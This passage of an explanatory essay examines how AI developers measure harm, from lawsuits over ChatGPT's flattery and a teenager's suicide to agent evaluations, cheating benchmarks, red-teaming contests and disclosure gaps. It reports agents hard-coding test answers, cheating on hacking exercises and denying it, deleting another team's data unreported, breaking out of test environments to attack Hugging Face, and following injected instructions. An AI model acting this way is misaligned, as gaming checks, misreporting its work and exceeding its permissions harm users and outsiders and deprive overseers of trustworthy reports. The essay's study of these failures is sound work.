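In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT since March, and it had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. These conversations began before the April update, so the update can't fully explain ChatGPT's dangerous behaviour. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, but after the suit it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and by October it had built a test for such conversations. The suit may well have prompted that test, but it can't have started the work on emotional dependence, which OpenAI had mentioned in the GPT-5 card nearly three weeks before the suit.

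By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The *Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most of the suits it counted allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings, squeezing months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI did not respond to NJBIZ's request for comment.

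State governments acted too late to have caused the 2025 tests. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to demand more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy "a design feature". Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust.

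OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, after Florida sued, so the states may have influenced that product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern earlier versions of ChatGPT. It also reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found some of the new protections don't work as intended.

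### Why nobody had measured flattery

Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the lack of earlier tests. Flattery was common enough for OpenAI to measure it in an ordinary A/B test within months, and Anthropic had shown how to test for it years earlier.

Severe distress is harder to measure in an A/B test. Detecting a 10% change in the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania takes about 2.3 million users per group, by the usual rule of thumb. But offline tests avoid that problem, and OpenAI could have written them before August 2025.

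OpenAI measured some harms in separate safety work. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but hadn't yet begun to search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The tests that could block a launch also focused on misuse. The safety work therefore left out the harm that HH was most likely to cause.

The division between teams explains more. The researchers who studied emotional reliance had no test in the launch process, and the team that noticed the problem could not block the launch. Lambert, a researcher who writes about training methods, considers the episode a simple training and evaluation error. He says the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies barely think about user retention. He also points out that long conversations cost OpenAI money, so it gains less from prolonged use than a social network does.

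But the people who train a model don't necessarily decide whether to launch it. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and HH did well on it. An honest mistake in training can explain why the model flattered people, but not why managers released it after their own experts objected. The profit motive and an engineer's ordinary trust in numbers are both plausible reasons for the release, and either would have led to the same choice.

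Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the update and what result would have stopped its release. OpenAI's post-mortem answers neither question, but documents disclosed in the lawsuits may eventually answer them.

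## Whether agent products are repeating the pattern

When a chatbot calls a bad business idea brilliant, the user still decides what to do, but an agent acts on the user's behalf. The user gives it a task, such as booking a hotel or clearing space on a server, and the model behind it picks an action, such as searching the web, running a command or paying a bill. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit.

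Developers mostly test whether the agent finished the task, and Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that research papers also lean towards technical metrics. Most companies began selling agents well after the disputes over Facebook's ranking, so they could have measured harm from the start.

### What a completed task can hide

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security flaws, asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using and did not report it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The agent would have passed a test that checked only the free space.

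An agent can also buy something without the user's approval or leak private information. Leaks may start with an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The agent may follow the hidden instructions and still complete the user's task, so the user sees nothing wrong.

Some agents cheat on the task itself, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model can earn a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that sorts any list and supply three tests. An agent could pass them by writing the three expected answers into the code, but the function would fail on other lists. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes such hard-coded answers as a common form of cheating.

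The victim may also be someone who never used the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

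*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints that users have posted about agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions, 237 unauthorised access and 49 misused credentials. The site rates 121 incidents as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and the site has no way to count the tasks that went well, so the list doesn't show how often agents do harm. But these users could say what an agent did to them, which is much harder for someone whose feed has slowly become worse.

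### Seventy tasks completed, fifty within the rules

Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 test tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those, for instance by paying before the user has confirmed the price. Its success rate is 70%, and its rule-abiding success rate is 50%. The developer then tries a version that asks for confirmation less often:

| Out of 100 tasks | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
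| Completed | 70 | 76 |
| Completed, but broke a rule | 20 | 30 |
| Completed within the rules | 50 | 46 |
| Failed and broke a rule | 5 | 9 |
| Broke a rule in any task | 25 | 39 |

The new version scores six points higher than the current one on a launch test that counts completed tasks, but four points lower on the stricter score. The stricter score still leaves out harm in failed tasks. An agent might send a passport scan to the wrong hotel and then fail to get a room, so the developer also needs the last row.

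None of these scores measures how serious a violation was. An agent that opens one unnecessary file counts the same as an agent that wipes a customer's database. A company could set a separate limit for irreversible actions, but it would need many test runs to show that they are rare. If an agent does no serious damage in n similar runs, the true rate is probably below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 runs without serious damage. Developers can do these runs on simulated computers without risking harm to customers, whereas Facebook could learn how people reacted to a new ranking only by showing it to them.

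### How benchmarks detect broken rules and cheating

ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks on websites, calls its stricter score "completion under policy". Such a score needs rules that software can check. Software can easily check "don't pay before the user confirms" from the order of events in the agent's log, but not "be considerate". It also has to examine the whole log, because an agent can read a confidential file without changing anything.

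Cheating is harder to count because a successful cheat looks like a completed task. One solution is to put a known shortcut into each task and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such shortcuts to a popular set of coding and command-line tasks. Software can then detect those particular cheats without people or language models having to judge every log.

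*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on longer tasks with more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or working out the answer from information left nearby. In the conference version, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not reduce task success, so, like LinkedIn's reordered lists of job candidates, the protection had no measurable downside. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, so a test that is too easy can make an agent look safer than it is.

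The gap between the two kinds of score can be almost as large in practice as in the invented example. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. With one run per model and exercise, that is 210 passes in 506 runs, with 78 of the passes achieved by cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

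Some of the cheating consisted of finding a published solution online, which would be sensible in many jobs. It harmed nobody directly, but it made the scores a misleading measure of whether the model could solve a new problem.

Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, Dreadnode's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four the instructions made cheating more common. Developers also can't rely on asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

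Earlier audits of similar exercises found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Dreadnode found it in at least 15% of logs and 37% of successful runs. Dreadnode sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but it audited every run individually. The earlier audits covered other models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

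A developer has little reason to be the first to correct its scores. If it subtracts passes obtained by cheating, it might publish 26% while a rival with an equally good model publishes 42%. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a well-known set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating. Customers can't compare corrected scores with uncorrected ones, so all developers would have to apply the same correction to make their scores comparable.

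Testing agents one at a time can also underestimate the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. Customers who run agents in teams need tests of whole teams, because a test of single agents would miss this spread, just as an A/B test on a social network misses harassment that spreads beyond the test group.

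### What companies that run agents check

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, including 86 who had one in regular or trial use. Increasing productivity was a reason for using agents in 80% of cases, and reducing risk was a reason in 12%. These figures don't show what the teams measured, but the teams found productivity easier to measure than risk reduction. They often measured productivity by timing a job with and without the agent, but needed longer to tell whether an agent had reduced a risk.

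About 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to judge their agents' work. Three quarters used A/B tests or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks, partly because few benchmarks suited their work and good ones were hard to build. A person can notice an odd payment even if nobody defined a metric for it. But a reviewer who sees only the finished report won't know that the agent opened confidential files to write it. Informal judgments also don't set a fixed limit for the next version to meet.

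Many teams limited harm without measuring it. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Slightly more than half of the agents served a company's own employees, and some teams said they started with employees because mistakes would matter less and colleagues could watch the agents more closely.

Such limits work well for short tasks. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 5% over ten steps but 63% over 200. A company that removes the human check to let an agent work all day would therefore need better evidence that each step is safe.

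The researchers found most of these teams through their own contacts. The survey ended in October 2025, so practice may have changed since. However, companies often already have the data for a harm metric. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), commercial monitoring software records an agent's actions, costs, delays, graded output and, increasingly, user feedback. Libraries for building recommenders had data on clicks but no record of which items were harmful. An agent's log usually includes actions such as deleting a file or placing an order, so the company only needs to record whether the user had allowed them.

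### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each, such as its price, the tools it can use, and whether outsiders had tested it. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), and found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents.

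Of the 1,350 entries, 227 were blank. If the two counts use the same definition, developers left out about 8% of the information on topics other than safety, so they were evidently able to document their products when they wanted to.

Staufer and colleagues used public material and did not test the agents, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a company ran no test. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and the companies that build them might rely on the model developer's safety report. But that report can't show what happens once a company connects the model to its own payment system. Research on AI ethics has the same gap. Of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, 57% assess the model and 43% assess its output.

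Staufer and colleagues also found that most developers publish little about their agents' effects on society. By default, most agents don't tell the people they deal with that they are AI, which makes it harder for an outsider to complain to the right company.

The largest developers publish more, including frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from a group that campaigns on AI risk, says the companies were updating these frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But some frameworks still had no numerical thresholds, no truly independent audits and no clear statement of who decides. OpenAI had left similar gaps in the promises it made after the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

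### Why developers pay for attacks on their own agents

Developers have done the most to measure attacks by outsiders. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run contests that pay people for making models break their rules. Its chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that contestants in the first one could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. In October 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection.

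Kahn reports that this became a major security concern as companies let agents browse the web and act for their users. If a bank's agent pays a thief, the bank loses money immediately and can blame the agent's developer. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to measure the risk, much as crashes gave platforms a reason to set guardrails on reliability.

Evidence that business customers demanded the measurements is mostly indirect. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers developers findings they can cite in a model card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It also offers developers entering regulated fields evidence that will satisfy "regulators and auditors". Gray Swan evidently expects developers to need outside figures, but a sales page can't show how many customers ask for them or whether a bad result has ever delayed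 a release.

The published rates are also easy to misread because they describe single attempts. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. A company deciding how far to trust an agent has to estimate how many attempts an attacker can make, and an attacker with automated tools can make a great many.

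### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of leading models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats every variant five times. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The results for 20 models differ enormously:

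| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little because the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would find the model useless. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so customers can check for this.

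How often a model cheats may not show how easy it is to attack. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, although they cheated more than their main rivals. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, apparently counting any success within 15 attempts. A single safety ranking of agents would hide these differences.

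Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, so it benefits if developers worry about their rankings. A developer that buys these tests may also learn what kinds of behaviour Gray Swan looks for. The company says that it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its results don't always favour its clients, since a Google model came last. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are fair.

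The tracker could change what developers measure even if no law refers to it. It applies the same definition of cheating to every developer, so one no longer looks worse than its rivals just because it counted honestly. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said people want to know that a model has "reasonable alignment in there by default". Businesses can now compare suppliers on cheating as well as price and speed. But the tracker is only days old, so it can't yet be why any listed model cheats less than its predecessor.

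### The White House accord

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

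The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord also covers only some of the businesses that sell agents. Many of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index come from other companies, which add their own tools and permissions to a model that one of the six developed.

Whether the auditors affect launches will depend on what they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an auditor should check a developer's safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". For an agent, that would mean logs of test runs, rules for counting a failure and a list of releases that went ahead despite a bad result. An auditor who received only a table of success rates would depend on the company as much as Guidehouse did in the housing case.

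The accord followed a summer of widely reported incidents, and the timing suggests that the incidents influenced it. But legal deadlines were also approaching, and the companies may have hoped that voluntary commitments would prevent stricter laws.

### Customers, outsiders and slow effects

Agents are only partly repeating the history of recommenders. When an agent deletes a customer's database, a log shows when it happened, and the customer wants compensation. A teenager who sleeps badly after months of late-night scrolling may never connect the two, and the advertiser who pays for the app loses nothing. Developers of agents therefore have good commercial reasons to measure deleted data, mistaken payments and successful attacks. They can do this before release by repeating a risky situation thousands of times.

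These reasons are much weaker when an agent harms someone other than its user. An agent that floods a small website with requests while comparing prices might save its user money and cost the site's owner far more. The user is satisfied and the task counts as a success. Unless the site's owner works out who is responsible, the developer may never hear about the harm.

The incidents of 2026 show that disclosure can depend heavily on who the victim is. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. A large AI company has security staff and a public platform, which the owner of a neglected wiki probably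 lacks.

Developers could measure harm to outsiders with the same methods they use for harm to customers. A simulated task can include a stranger's website, a rival's account or another team's files, and the agent can lose points for damaging them. Gray Swan already does this with a shared file store, but that store belongs to the customer's own organisation, which has a reason to protect it. Someone still has to decide that damage to outsiders should also stop a release, even though outsiders don't choose the agent or pay for it.

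Slow effects on users are also easy to miss. An agent that handles someone's correspondence for a year might complete every task and still leave them less able to do it themselves, or lead them to approve payments without reading the details. Gray Swan's tracker includes tests for flattery and manipulative design, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% and 30.7%, but short tests can't show what months of use do to a person. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that when an agent fails to win people over, monitoring software records only that use fell, not why. If a user became too dependent on an agent, the same data would show rising use, which most companies would count as a success.
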